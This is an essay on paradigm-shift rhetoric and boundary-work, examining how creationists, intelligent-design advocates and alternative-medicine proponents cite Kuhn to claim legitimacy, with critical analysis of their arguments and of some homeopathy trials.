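# Citing Kuhn to Claim Legitimacy: Paradigm-Shift Rhetoric and Boundary-Work in Contested Fields

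## Kuhn's account of science and what people gain by citing it

Thomas Kuhn was an American physicist who turned to the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that long stretches of settled research alternate with upheavals in which scientists replace their working theory, along with some of their methods and their idea of a good answer, so a science does not grow simply by accumulating facts. The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from this book. Since 1962, people outside established science or at its edge have cited it to argue that others should take them seriously. They include creationists, advocates of alternative medicine, scientists who reject their own field's consensus, founders of new disciplines and some researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

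Kuhn began with a puzzle about discarded theories. A historian who reads Aristotle on motion, or eighteenth-century chemists on combustion, finds careful people with reasons for what they believed. If we call their beliefs myths, then the methods of science sometimes produce myths. If we call them science, then science has included beliefs that contradict today's. Kuhn chose to call them science and concluded that old theories "are not in principle unscientific because they have been discarded". People whose theories experts have rejected can take comfort from this, although Kuhn was writing about theories that experts had once accepted.

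### The stages, with chemistry as the example

In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory, and this is one of the cases Kuhn develops most fully. It shows nearly every stage of his account except the earliest, in which several schools compete. Kuhn places that stage of chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave, but he uses electricity to describe it in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of the book.

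In the early 1700s there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena and had trouble explaining conduction. Others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Nobody could take a common foundation for granted, so each writer started from the beginning and devoted as much attention to arguing with the other schools as to studying nature. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists but judged their combined output "something less than science". Such a field is preparadigmatic, meaning it has competing schools and no shared achievement that fixes its problems and standards.

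The schools fade when one of them produces work that attracts most of the next generation. In electricity, that work was Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm. At the start of his third chapter, he wrote that a paradigm wins this status by doing better than its rivals on a handful of problems that practitioners have "come to recognize as acute". So practitioners judge a paradigm by how well it solves problems that already worry them. But a new paradigm need not solve even one problem completely, and its success at first is largely a promise. Franklin, for example, never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

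Lavoisier inherited the paradigm of phlogiston theory. Chemists held that bodies burn because they are rich in phlogiston, a substance released during burning. They thought metals were earths combined with phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

Under a paradigm, scientists practise normal science: they solve puzzles that arise from the paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn called this "mopping-up" and thought that most scientists spend their careers on it. He also thought its narrowness was useful because it drives people to study a small part of nature in detail they would never otherwise attempt. For example, Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differed from ordinary air, and Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele then developed ways to tell many more gases apart. All of them believed in phlogiston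 and often used the theory to design their experiments.

An anomaly is a result that the paradigm cannot explain. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, which is hard to explain if roasting drives something out of them. For about a century this troubled few people, because wood and most other natural bodies lose weight in the fire and not everyone took weight to measure the quantity of matter. The gain became hard to dismiss once chemists began to use the balance routinely and to absorb Newton's theory of gravity.

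Defenders of the phlogiston theory replied that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that fire particles might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. According to Kuhn's account in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* and the chapter after it, by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases, and it was getting harder to know what the theory was. Kuhn called this a crisis, a state in which persistent anomalies make a field's practitioners lose confidence and their research starts to resemble that of the early competing schools.

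Kuhn argues that Lavoisier already doubted the phlogiston theory and so was ready to see oxygen as a new gas when Priestley could not. Late in 1772 Lavoisier left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his view that burning bodies absorb part of the air. In 1774 Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for common air with less phlogiston than usual. Both men ran the standard nitric oxide test for the "goodness" of air. It gave a result close to that for common air, and neither man at first recognised a new gas. By 1777 Lavoisier had decided that it was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and he built a new theory of combustion on it, but Priestley never agreed.

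A new period of normal science followed this revolution. Few chemists, Kuhn wrote, hesitated more than a decade before deciding that Lavoisier's theory fitted the facts better. But phlogiston had explained why metals are alike and Lavoisier's theory did not, so for much of the nineteenth century chemists no longer counted that kind of failure against a theory.

Historians have questioned this account. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, a reassessment that draws on the historian Carleton Perrin, a general sense of crisis spread among French chemists only after Lavoisier openly attacked phlogiston in a 1785 paper, when he already had a reasonably full theory of his own. If so, the new theory helped cause the crisis, and Kuhn's order of events fails in one of his main examples. Scholars also disagree about how far evidence alone decided the matter. The philosopher Philip Kitcher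 grants that neither theory had a clear empirical advantage at first, but argues that the phlogiston theories could not account for the findings of the 1780s. Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, considers Kitcher the best defender of that older view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is controversial whether any revolution has been Kuhnian in the strict sense.

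### Incommensurability and the trouble with "paradigm"

Kuhn thought that the two sides in such a dispute could never fully settle it by proof, because rival paradigms lack a fully shared vocabulary and set of standards for comparing them. He called this incommensurability, a term that Paul Feyerabend, his colleague at Berkeley, put into print in the same year. A phlogiston chemist expected a theory to explain why metals are alike and a follower of Lavoisier did not, so each could judge his own theory the better one. The same word can also mean different things to the two sides. People who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved took "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays put. Kuhn even wrote that the two sides "practice their trades in different worlds", though he admitted that he could not explain the phrase. Each side defends its paradigm with arguments that presuppose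 it. Kuhn wrote that in choosing a paradigm, as in a political revolution, there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

Kuhn described communication between supporters of rival paradigms as partial, and he listed considerations that do persuade scientists, such as greater numerical precision or an unexpected prediction. For example, Siméon Poisson, an opponent of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, derived from it the seemingly absurd result that the shadow of a round disk should have a bright spot at its centre. Fresnel showed that the spot was there, and French opposition to the theory collapsed. Kuhn also said that scientists usually adopt a new paradigm only if it seems to resolve some outstanding and generally recognised problem that nothing else can, and promises to keep most of the problem-solving ability of the theory it replaces.

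The word "paradigm" is also ambiguous. Margaret Masterman, a British philosopher sympathetic to Kuhn, counted 21 senses of it in his book, though Kuhn reported her count as at least 22 in a 1969 postscript. He attributed most of the variation to loose style and reduced the senses to two. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a concrete achievement, a solved problem on which others model their work. In the broad sense, it is everything the members of a scientific community share, including their theories, values and techniques.

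The broad sense of "paradigm" is much more useful to anyone who wants to claim one, because almost any group with common beliefs and a journal has a paradigm in that sense. In the narrow sense, the group must have solved something. Kuhn had left open whether parts of social science had a paradigm at all. According to the New Atlantis essay *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, many social scientists answered that each of their competing schools had its own, and that their work was therefore scientific in much the way physics is. In the postscript, Kuhn granted that early schools have paradigms of a kind, but he held that a mature field has a special kind that supplies puzzles and the means of solving them.

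### Four arguments that people build on Kuhn

People who cite Kuhn for legitimacy have different aims. Those who use the crisis argument want a hearing for a rival theory.

- Premise 1: When a ruling theory shows Kuhn's signs of crisis, its rivals deserve a hearing.
- Premise 2: The ruling theory in our field shows those signs.
- Conclusion: Our theory deserves a hearing.

A creationist might argue, for example, that schools should teach the alternative to Darwin's theory because biologists keep patching it. Kuhn lends some support to the idea that a theory in trouble should face a rival. He wrote of astronomy in Copernicus's day that "the time had come to give a competitor a chance". But when Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, the earth-centred system had no problems for a rival to solve, and Kuhn saw no obvious reason why anyone should have taken Aristarchus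 seriously.

Most of the dispute is over the second premise. Kuhn argued in *The Response to Crisis* that scientific theories face anomalies all the time. For sixty years astronomers who used Newton's theory to calculate the motion of the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth, got only half the observed value. They waited, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake lay in the mathematics. A list of unexplained results is therefore weak evidence of crisis. A loss of confidence among practitioners would show one, and whether biologists have lost confidence in evolution is a question of fact. Even a real crisis may end with the old theory solving the problem, or with scientists setting the problem aside for a later generation.

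The separate-standards argument is a request for exemption.

- Premise 1: Each paradigm has its own standards of evidence, and no neutral standard stands above them.
- Premise 2: We work in a different paradigm from yours.
- Conclusion: Your tests do not apply to us.

A homeopath might decline a randomised trial on the grounds that homeopathy treats the whole person and so doesn't share the trial's standards. But Kuhn described only a partial failure of shared standards, and it is doubtful that this invalidates any particular test. Lavoisier and Priestley held rival theories, yet they heated the same red oxide and ran the same test on the gas. If a remedy's advocates and critics agree that it should make patients better, they already share a standard. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the crisis argument, because a challenger who claims to do better on the old theory's unsolved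 problems has accepted a common measure of what solves them.

Other claimants treat the rejection of their ideas as a sign of legitimacy. This is the resistance argument, and its popular form is the Galileo gambit ("they laughed at Galileo too").

- Premise 1: Experts resist revolutionary ideas, including ones that later prove right.
- Premise 2: Experts reject our idea.
- Conclusion: Their rejection counts in our favour.

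Someone who denies that HIV causes AIDS might tell an audience that the establishment persecuted Galileo too. Kuhn offers plenty of support for the premise that experts sometimes reject sound ideas. He quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, and he held that lifelong resistance breaks no rule of science. But rejection counts in the denier's favor only if experts reject sound ideas more often than unsound ones. Kuhn traced resistance to scientists' general confidence that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems, and that confidence would work against good and bad challengers alike. Finding out whether experts reject sound ideas more often requires examining the record of dissidents in particular fields.

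With the youth argument, finally, a field buys time.

- Premise 1: A field that has no paradigm yet cannot meet the standards of a mature science.
- Premise 2: Our field has no paradigm yet.
- Conclusion: Nobody should hold us to those standards.

An AI alignment researcher might answer a demand for experimental results by saying that the field is preparadigmatic. Kuhn's account gives this reply some support, since he counted the members of the early schools as scientists and called the road to consensus "extraordinarily arduous". But he also found it surprising that the disagreements of the early schools should ever largely disappear, so the lack of a paradigm today is no sign that one is coming. The early electricians did experiments without a paradigm, so lacking one doesn't by itself excuse a field from producing experimental results. It remains an open question which standards a young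 field may set aside and which it must keep.

People usually make all four arguments to outsiders, such as school boards, patients, judges and funders. Kuhn, however, left the choice between paradigms to specialists alone, and he described a strong unwritten rule in science against appeals "to heads of state or to the populace at large".

The claimants believe that at least one of the four arguments holds in their case. Kuhn rejected several of the conclusions that admirers drew from his book. His political critics, among them the sociologist Steve Fuller, think that he protected established science from criticism, which would make him a strange ally for outsiders. Sociologists who study boundary-work ask what people gain by making such arguments. Boundary-work is Thomas Gieryn's term for the ways people attribute features to science to include some claims and exclude others. Philosophers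 of demarcation disagree about whether any rule can separate science from pseudoscience, and so about whether it is useful to ask if a claim is science.

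## Creationists and intelligent design: the claim that Darwinism is in crisis

Young-earth creationists, who hold that God made the world within the last ten thousand years or so, were citing Kuhn by 1979. In April of that year their magazine *Ex Nihilo*, the forerunner of *Creation*, published I. Scott's *The Revolution Called Evolution*, which applied *Structure* to Darwin's theory. Greg Neyman, a Christian who accepts an old earth and writes rebuttals of such articles, complained in his review only that Scott exaggerated how many people had given up the Bible because of Darwin. Kuhn appeals to creationists because his account suggests that a theory established by one revolution can be overturned by another.

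Michael Denton, an Australian biochemist, gave the claim its usual name with his book *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985). He argued, without appealing to Genesis, that living things fall into distinct types with no working intermediates between them. He attributed the theory's survival to "the priority of the paradigm", a phrase that echoes one of Kuhn's chapter titles. Thirty years later, in an essay for the journal *Inference*, Denton said that his position had not changed. He granted that natural selection explains the beaks of the Galápagos finches, where a few genes control the shape and small useful steps are easy to imagine, but he denied that it explains the features that define larger groups. Most longicorn beetles, for example, have eleven joints in their antennae, but one family mostly has twelve. In the 1890s, William Bateson asked Darwin's followers whether the twelfth joint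 began as a useless stub and grew over many generations, and Denton thinks they still have not answered him.

### Jonathan Wells's version

The biologist Jonathan Wells, a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, worked out the Kuhnian argument most fully. The institute is the Seattle think tank behind much of the campaign for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than unguided natural processes do. Wells's essay *Is Darwinism a Theory in Crisis?* first appeared in *The Comprehensive Guide to Science and Faith* (2021), an anthology from a Christian publisher, and the institute serialised it in October 2022.

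Wells begins by conceding that a poor fit with the evidence does not put a theory in crisis, since critics have complained about Darwinism's fit for decades without displacing it. He argues that scientists drop an established theory only when they have another to adopt, so Darwinism will stay dominant until "large numbers of scientists embrace a competing idea". He therefore looks in Kuhn for signs of a revolution already under way, and finds three of them in biology.

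One mark is a dispute over what counts as science. Wells recalls that Newton's critics dismissed gravity as an occult quality, and that in 1938 the chemist Walther Nernst angrily told the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker that it was unscientific to give the universe an age. The American Astronomical Society similarly declared in 2005 that intelligent design "fails to meet the basic definition of a scientific idea". Wells replies that design advocates do have evidence and peer-reviewed work, but that the two sides define science differently. In his account, most biologists look only for natural explanations, while design advocates follow the evidence wherever it leads. His strongest evidence is a 1999 letter to *Nature* in which a biologist wrote that science excludes a designer "even if all the data point to" one.

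Another sign is the spread of competing versions of the old theory, which Kuhn did list among the symptoms of a breakdown in normal science. Wells takes his examples from within biology. In 2007 the biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked whether the field needed an "extended evolutionary synthesis". The next year he and fifteen colleagues met near Vienna, and their 2010 essays challenged the ideas that evolution works only by gradually accumulating small variations and that DNA is the only thing organisms inherit. James Shapiro argued in 2011 that cells reorganise their own genomes in purposeful ways. In 2014 *Nature* printed a debate on whether evolutionary theory needed a rethink. Gerd Müller opened a 2016 meeting at the Royal Society in London by saying that current theory does not explain where new anatomical structures come from. Wells admits that these critics do not support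 intelligent design and cites them only as evidence of dissatisfaction.

The last mark is institutional resistance. Wells describes Roger DeHart, a schoolteacher who lost his biology class after giving students articles that questioned parts of neo-Darwinian theory, and Günter Bechly, a palaeontologist who had to leave a Stuttgart museum after he publicly supported intelligent design. Wells also recounts submitting a paper on cell biology that did not mention design. The journal editor accepted it, then asked whether he was the Jonathan Wells "of intelligent design fame". When Wells said yes, the editor sent the paper to another reader, who wrote a hostile review, and the journal rejected it.

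Wells repeats the familiar complaints about Kuhn's relativism and the many meanings of "paradigm", but his main objection is that Kuhn worked inside the Darwinian paradigm without noticing. Kuhn ended *Structure* by comparing the growth of science to natural selection, which has no goal. He later used the same comparison to answer the charge of relativism, saying that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles. Wells concludes that even Kuhn admitted that solving problems takes intelligent direction. This doesn't follow, and Kuhn's point was nearly the opposite, that science as a whole can improve without a fixed truth to guide it, even though scientists use intelligence to solve each puzzle.

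Wells makes a fairly modest version of the crisis argument. He is sure that Darwinism is "a theory in crisis" but leaves open whether intelligent design will win.

### Whether the signs point to a crisis

Only one of Wells's three marks, the spread of competing versions of the theory, bears directly on whether biologists have lost confidence in it. The other two, the dispute over the definition of science and the treatment of dissenters, mostly show how biologists deal with an idea they have already rejected.

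Most of the statements Wells quotes about what science is come from a dispute over schools. One is a letter to the governor of Ohio, and others are positions on what teachers should teach. American courts considered the same question in Arkansas in 1982 and in Dover, Pennsylvania, in 2005, where Steve Fuller testified for the defenders of intelligent design. The philosopher Robert Pennock wrote in a 2003 review for geneticists that most scientists had until recently been unaware of the organised opposition to evolution. They would probably have known of it sooner if it had grown out of problems in their own research. Scientists in every field also reject some claimants without their field being in trouble, as astronomers do when they tell astrologers that astrology is not science.

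The comparison with Newton is also weaker than Wells hopes. In Kuhn's account, physicists eventually gave up the older standard of explanation because they could not make Newton's *Principia* meet it and could not do their work without the book. Biologists have had no such reason to give up their standard. Wells does have a point about the letter to *Nature*. If biologists would reject a designer whatever the data showed, their rejection tells us little about the data. But one letter does not establish that they would, and a rule against supernatural explanations does not stop a design advocate from using the idea of a designer to predict something biologists want to know.

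The disputes within biology are Wells's strongest evidence, and at least one respectable philosopher of biology, John Dupré, has interpreted them much as he does. In 2012 Dupré wrote that creationists "are right about one thing", namely that the theory of evolution is in crisis. Dupré, who regards creationism as a threat to science, welcomed the crisis and cited Kuhn on paradigm shifts. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Another philosopher proclaims a nonexistent "crisis" in evolutionary biology* (2012), that Dupré had merely described new findings that add to the theory without drastically revising it. Pigliucci joined the argument, which then moved to other blogs. One contributor to Science 2.0 objected that Dupré was a philosopher, not an expert on evolution, but this is a poor objection because a philosopher can notice a crisis as well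 as anyone.

Kuhn defined a revolution as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one "in whole or in part". By Wells's own account, the biologists who proposed the extended synthesis in 2015 said that it kept the fundamentals of evolutionary theory and gave more weight to how organisms develop. They do not doubt that species share ancestors or that natural selection shapes them. Wells also reports that one participant at the Royal Society meeting blurted out, "Not God — we're excluding God." The phlogiston chemists of the 1770s were in much worse trouble, because they could no longer agree on what their theory said. The words "in part" leave some room for Dupré, and a biologist who came to believe that inheritance depends on much more than DNA might fairly call that change a small revolution. But that revolution would support the extended synthesis rather than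 intelligent design.

In a 1987 review of Denton's *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis*, Philip Spieth wrote that evolutionary biology was "in robust health" and that Denton had mistaken growing pains for a fatal illness. Biologists were then arguing over whether species change gradually or in bursts, but Spieth pointed out that neither side doubted that species were related. In 2006 Wells wrote that young supporters of design "know they are in the middle of a major scientific revolution". The science journalist Chris Mooney quoted the line in *Claiming Victory, Invoking Freedom* (2006) and answered that "Kuhn doesn't apply."

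Creationists and intelligent design advocates still claim that Darwinism is in crisis. The Universe Next Door, a Christian podcast, interviewed Paul Nelson of the Discovery Institute about a June 2022 *Guardian* article that asked whether biology needs a new theory of evolution, and presented the article as evidence of a current crisis. In July 2026 the French site Atlantico reported in *Darwin 2.0* that biologists were reviving a discredited, centuries-old idea to explain observations that the standard theory rules out, though the report begins by calling evolution a reality. That September, Coyne (2026) complained in *For the gazillionth time, New Atheism declared dead* that Stephen Meyer, the director of the Discovery Institute's Center for Science and Culture, had been declaring Darwin dead for decades with arguments that others had already rebutted. In November David Klinghoffer published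 a column headlined *Evolution Devolves: A Senile Science That Its Champions Can't Defend*.

*Is Darwinism a Theory in Crisis?* (2021), an episode of the institute's podcast ID the Future, says a crisis can last for decades, and Kuhn set no limit. But forty years is a long time for a field to be losing confidence in a theory whose core its internal critics still accept.

A healthy field would probably show much of what Wells describes. The biologist PZ Myers gave an example in *Wells: "Darwinism is Doomed" because we keep making progress* (2006). Researchers had found a gene that changed rapidly during human evolution and might help explain the human brain. Myers saw this as an ordinary, tentative step and was astonished that Wells took such progress as a sign of doom. Counting surprising results and competing explanations cannot distinguish a field in crisis from an active one. To show a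 crisis, Wells would need other evidence, such as biologists giving up on common descent or selection because they could no longer get results with them, and he doesn't offer any.

Wells takes his cases of institutional resistance from his own earlier book and from sympathetic outlets. He cites no employer's account, so it is hard to know how much each person's views affected the outcome. Even if he is right about every case, the resistance doesn't show that the challengers are right, because confident experts resist good and bad challengers alike. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn describes a profession shutting out people who cling to older views after a paradigm has won. A creationist whom biology departments won't hire could be either a challenger or one of these holdouts. If Wells's story about his own paper is accurate, the journal treated him unfairly, but that isn't evidence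 for or against design, which the paper didn't mention.

### Has intelligent design solved a puzzle?

By Kuhn's test, a new paradigm should solve a problem that scientists already recognise. Robert Price (1980), in *The Return of the Navel*, put young-earth creationists to a similar test. He found that they mostly attacked evolution, as if refuting it would establish creation, though other theories such as Lamarck's would remain possible. When they did propose a model, it created new problems. A 1973 book by William Boardman, Robert Koontz and Henry Morris made the universe ten thousand years old or less, so they had to explain how we see objects billions of light years away. They suggested that God might have created the light already on its way to us, that astronomers might have the distances badly wrong, or that light might take a short cut through curved space and never travel for more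 than about sixteen years. Price called the creation paradigm "almost all epicycle", after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep the earth at the centre.

Price also objected that creationists get their model from scripture. Kuhn's work gives this objection less support, because he accepted that scientists adopt theories for all sorts of reasons and thought that sun worship had helped make Kepler a Copernican. The problem with the creation model is that creationists did not go on to develop it, as some of them recognised. *Biblical Naturalism* (1994), a creationist paper, was still urging them to present their alternative paradigm in an organised way.

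Denton offered what looked like a real anomaly. Nearly all organisms have a protein called cytochrome c, and its structure varies from species to species. Denton noticed that the bacterial version differs by about the same amount, roughly 65 to 70 percent, from the versions in vertebrates, insects, plants and yeasts. He reasoned that if life had passed from bacteria through fish to mammals, some versions should lie in between.

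Spieth answered that Denton had confused cousins with ancestors. Living bacteria are not the ancestors of dogs and turtles but very distant cousins, equally related to both, just as two sisters are equally related to a cousin they share. Fish and humans are equally far from lampreys because they share the same last common ancestor with them. Common descent therefore predicts roughly equal differences, provided that the protein changes at a similar rate in each line. Spieth added that Denton's own table shows the expected family tree, with the horse's protein closest to the turtle's, then the fish's, then the insect's, and furthest from the bacterium's. The theory that was supposedly in crisis could therefore account for Denton's anomaly. According to Sean McDowell's *Is Evolution A Theory in Crisis?* (2016), Denton now believes in common descent and prefers to explain the diversity of life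 by natural laws other than Darwin's.

Design advocates also point to "junk DNA", the large part of the genome that many biologists think does nothing useful. They argue that a designer would be unlikely to fill a genome with rubbish, so most of it should have a function. Sandwalk's *Jonathan Wells illustrates zombie science by revisiting junk DNA* (2017) accused Wells of misunderstanding the science and repeating the same mistakes years later. But even if most of the genome were useful, this would not favour design, because natural selection preserves useful DNA too.

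Design advocates' most promising puzzle is the origin of new anatomical structures, which Müller raised at the Royal Society. Biologists recognise it as a problem, and it is close to the one Denton has pressed since 1985. Design advocates answer that an intelligent cause is responsible. So far, that answer hasn't given biologists further research to do, unlike Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, which did so for electricians.

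In Giberson, Wells and colleagues' forum *Sparks Fly Over Intelligent Design*, Wells blamed leading journals for part of this, arguing that they print hostile reviews of books on design and refuse the authors space to reply. That may well have made it harder to win over biologists. However, design advocates have their own research institute and journal, *BIO-Complexity*, so they could publish a solution there, and biologists who found it useful would have a reason to adopt it.

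### Mayr's objection to Kuhn

Both sides of the dispute described so far take Kuhn's stages for granted. Ernst Mayr, one of the biologists who joined Darwin's theory to genetics in the mid-twentieth century, thought that the stages fit the history of biology badly. His book *What Makes Biology Unique?* (2004) has a chapter titled "Do Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions take place?" In an interview for Web of Stories, Mayr said that biology had seen many revolutions and that "they do not at all go on like Kuhn says". As he read Kuhn, a new paradigm suddenly and completely replaces the old one and then dominates for decades. After 1859, however, most biologists accepted common descent fairly quickly but argued about natural selection until the 1930s and 1940s, and several theories of how evolution works coexisted during that time. Mayr held that biology has no long quiet periods of normal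 science, only a steady series of larger and smaller changes, and that its old and new theories need not be incommensurable.

If Mayr is right, Wells loses his best evidence. Competing versions of a theory are a symptom of crisis only in a field that normally has one version, and evolutionary biology has seldom been such a field. The meetings near Vienna and in London then look routine. But defenders of evolution also cannot reassure people that biology is in a settled period of normal science, since there may never have been one.

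A design advocate could reply that Mayr was defending a theory he had helped to build. He was not neutral, but anyone can check how long biologists argued about natural selection. Wells thought Kuhn too Darwinian, while Mayr thought him not Darwinian enough. In Mayr's view, biologists keep proposing variations on their theories and the successful ones survive. A design advocate who accepts that history can still argue that Darwin's theory is false, but would have to argue from the biology rather than from Kuhn.

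## Alternative medicine and parapsychology: the claim that ordinary tests do not apply

Creationists cite Kuhn to argue that an established theory is failing. Advocates of alternative medicine more often cite him to argue that doctors should not judge such treatments by the usual tests. Parapsychologists, who study claimed abilities such as telepathy, instead adopted their critics' laboratory methods.

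### The case for separate standards

The tests in dispute belong to evidence-based medicine, a movement that since the early 1990s has ranked kinds of medical evidence by reliability, with randomised controlled trials near the top. In these trials, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the treatment or a comparison, often a placebo that looks the same. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which.

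*Implications of Evidence Based Medicine For Complementary & Alternative Medicine*, which Wainwright Churchill published in the *Journal of Chinese Medicine* in the late 1990s, made the Kuhnian case against relying on such trials. Churchill argued that no paradigm has absolute truth and that each looks mistaken from inside another, so doctors have no neutral position from which to judge Chinese medicine. The researcher Adrian White had written that nothing suggests that energy circulates in meridians, the channels that guide acupuncturists. Churchill replied that White had treated *qi* as if it meant what physicists mean by energy, when the word takes its meaning from Chinese medical theory as a whole. Churchill uses Kuhn fairly here, since Kuhn had said much the same about the word "earth".

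Churchill also asked what it means for a treatment to work. A patient's symptoms might disappear, or she might come to terms with them. Measuring only symptoms in a trial assumes that only the first counts as working.

The argument is persuasive about *qi*, but a patient can report whether her knee still hurts without anyone translating "hurts". Churchill also relies on shared standards, citing medical journals to show how many people conventional treatment kills, so both sides can probably count recoveries as well as deaths.

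The anthropologist Christine Barry made a more detailed case in *The role of evidence in alternative medicine* (2005), drawing on two years of observing homeopathy in South London, in clinics, classes and a support group. Homeopaths treat patients with highly diluted substances that are supposed to cause similar symptoms in healthy people. They choose a remedy to suit the patient's whole condition, including moods and habits, so two people with the same runny nose may get different remedies. The committed users she observed judged success over years and by more than symptoms. One woman counted her husband's decision to seek counselling as evidence that her own remedies were working.

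Barry accepted that it is sensible to offer patients only what works, but objected that trials measure short-term symptoms and miss changes in identity, relationships and the meaning of an illness. Her example was a 2002 trial that gave butterbur to everyone with hay fever, but that trial compared a herbal extract with an antihistamine and did not test homeopathy. A larger difficulty is that many of the users she studied took their new beliefs about health as evidence of homeopathy's power, while those who kept their old beliefs tended to say it had failed. If such changes count as benefits, a therapy succeeds partly by persuading people that it works.

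Barry's evidence explains why people value homeopathy, and a health service might learn from it. But it cannot separate the effect of the remedy from that of a long conversation with an attentive person.

### Changing the standards

The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson (2005), in *Evidence-Based Alternative Medicine?*, rejected the request for exemption while sharing many of the complaints behind it. Drawing on the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, she argued that when everyone assumes a single standard, an appeal to difference sounds like an admission of failure. Such an appeal also defeats the researchers' purpose of finding out which treatments work. Borgerson thought that practitioners of all kinds could agree on basic principles, such as testing ideas against experience and trying to disprove them.

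She wanted alternative practitioners to help revise the ranking of evidence instead. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, she held that a scientific community is objective only if its diverse members actively criticise one another. She objected that trials often exclude patients with several illnesses, that their results describe an average patient, and that most are too short to show how poverty or diet affects health. She suggested more complex trials, longer follow-up and "n of 1" studies, which test a treatment on a single patient.

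This is a better argument than Churchill's, because doctors can check each criticism, and many already make them. But there are good reasons to rank randomised trials highly. Observational studies suggested for years that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, until a large randomised trial in 2002 found that a common form of it did not. Borgerson also cites a rough estimate that 80 percent of the treatments in North American hospitals and clinics had never been tested in a randomised trial. That looks like a reason to test more conventional treatments, rather than fewer alternative ones.

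### The replies of Vickers and Ernst

Andrew Vickers, a methodologist who worked on trials of complementary medicine, urged his colleagues to stop talking about paradigms. He thought the word encouraged crude generalisations and had become a bogeyman that people blamed for whatever they disliked. In *Message to complementary and alternative medicine* (2001), he also argued that before evidence-based medicine, tradition and influence settled most medical decisions, which put marginal therapies at a disadvantage. Britain's National Health Service, for example, offered physiotherapy widely and acupuncture rarely because only physiotherapy was in common use when the service began. Outsiders can use good trials to challenge that history, but if they reject trials, they have to win a power struggle.

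Vickers also pointed out that some leaders of evidence-based medicine had defended alternative therapies against critics who rejected them on theoretical grounds. One of them, Brian Haynes, described deep theories as tools "for snobs, oppressors, and wishful thinkers" and advised complementary medicine to embrace empiricism. Because a trial can show that a remedy works even if nobody understands how, this position concedes a lot to people whose theories sound absurd to doctors.

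Edzard Ernst began research on alternative medicine at the University of Exeter in 1993. In *Applying Science to SCAM* (2023), whose title abbreviates "so-called alternative medicine", he recalled its supporters telling him that their treatments could not be studied scientifically. Ernst answers that whether a remedy works cannot depend on which concept of knowledge we favour. A trial can test the claim that a flower remedy heals. Studies of what patients believe may be interesting, but they cannot show which treatment is best for which condition.

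Ernst is right about remedies sold as cures. He does not settle Churchill's question about which outcomes matter, but an advocate can answer that question by naming the outcome and measuring it in both groups.

### Individual prescriptions in a blinded trial

Homeopaths have a more specific objection to many trials. *Dissemination of evidence-based homeopathy before Brazilian medical institutions*, for example, dismisses trials for violating the homeopathic model by giving everyone with a disease the same medicine. Vithoulkas (2017), in *Serious mistakes in meta-analysis of homeopathic research*, similarly complained that researchers ignored individual prescribing. The objection is reasonable, but researchers can design trials that address it.

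Siewert, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic medication for seasonal allergic rhinitis*, did so with hay fever patients in Berlin and Munich. Doctors with at least five years' experience of homeopathy interviewed each patient for one to two hours and wrote an individual prescription. They faxed it to a pharmacy, which only then randomly assigned the patient to a group. One group got the remedy the doctor had chosen, another a standard remedy made from the plant *Galphimia glauca*, and the third a placebo, all as drops in identical bottles. About two weeks later the doctors could change their prescriptions, but the pharmacy made the change only for the first group and sent the others a new bottle of what they already had.

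The doctors therefore practised more or less as usual, and neither they nor their patients knew what was in the bottle. Fewer than one patient in five in any group correctly guessed which treatment they had received.

The main measure was a questionnaire on how much hay fever impairs daily life, scored from 0 to 6 (worst). All three groups began at about 2.9. In weeks three and four, the adjusted averages were 1.7 with individual remedies, 1.4 with placebo and 1.2 with *Galphimia*, differences that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.244). But the researchers recruited only 62 of the 270 patients they had planned, so they could not rule out a modest benefit.

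In the placebo group, 81 percent of participants improved by at least half a point. Supporters of homeopathy have cited a study at Bristol Homeopathic Hospital in which about 75 percent of patients benefited, but it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway.

A trial can also measure the value of the consultation, which Barry thought researchers overlooked. *A Randomized Three-Arm Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Study of Homeopathic Treatment of Children* (Brulé, Landau-Halpern and colleagues, 2024) assigned children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder to homeopathic consultations with a remedy, the same consultations with a placebo, or usual care. Over 28 weeks, parents' ratings of symptoms fell by 6.2 points with the remedy, 6.4 with the placebo and 2.2 with usual care. The remedy therefore added nothing detectable, but the consultations may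 have helped. The difference between placebo and usual care just missed the trial's threshold for significance (p = 0.026 against 0.025), and parents in the usual-care group knew that their children had not seen a homeopath, which may have affected their ratings.

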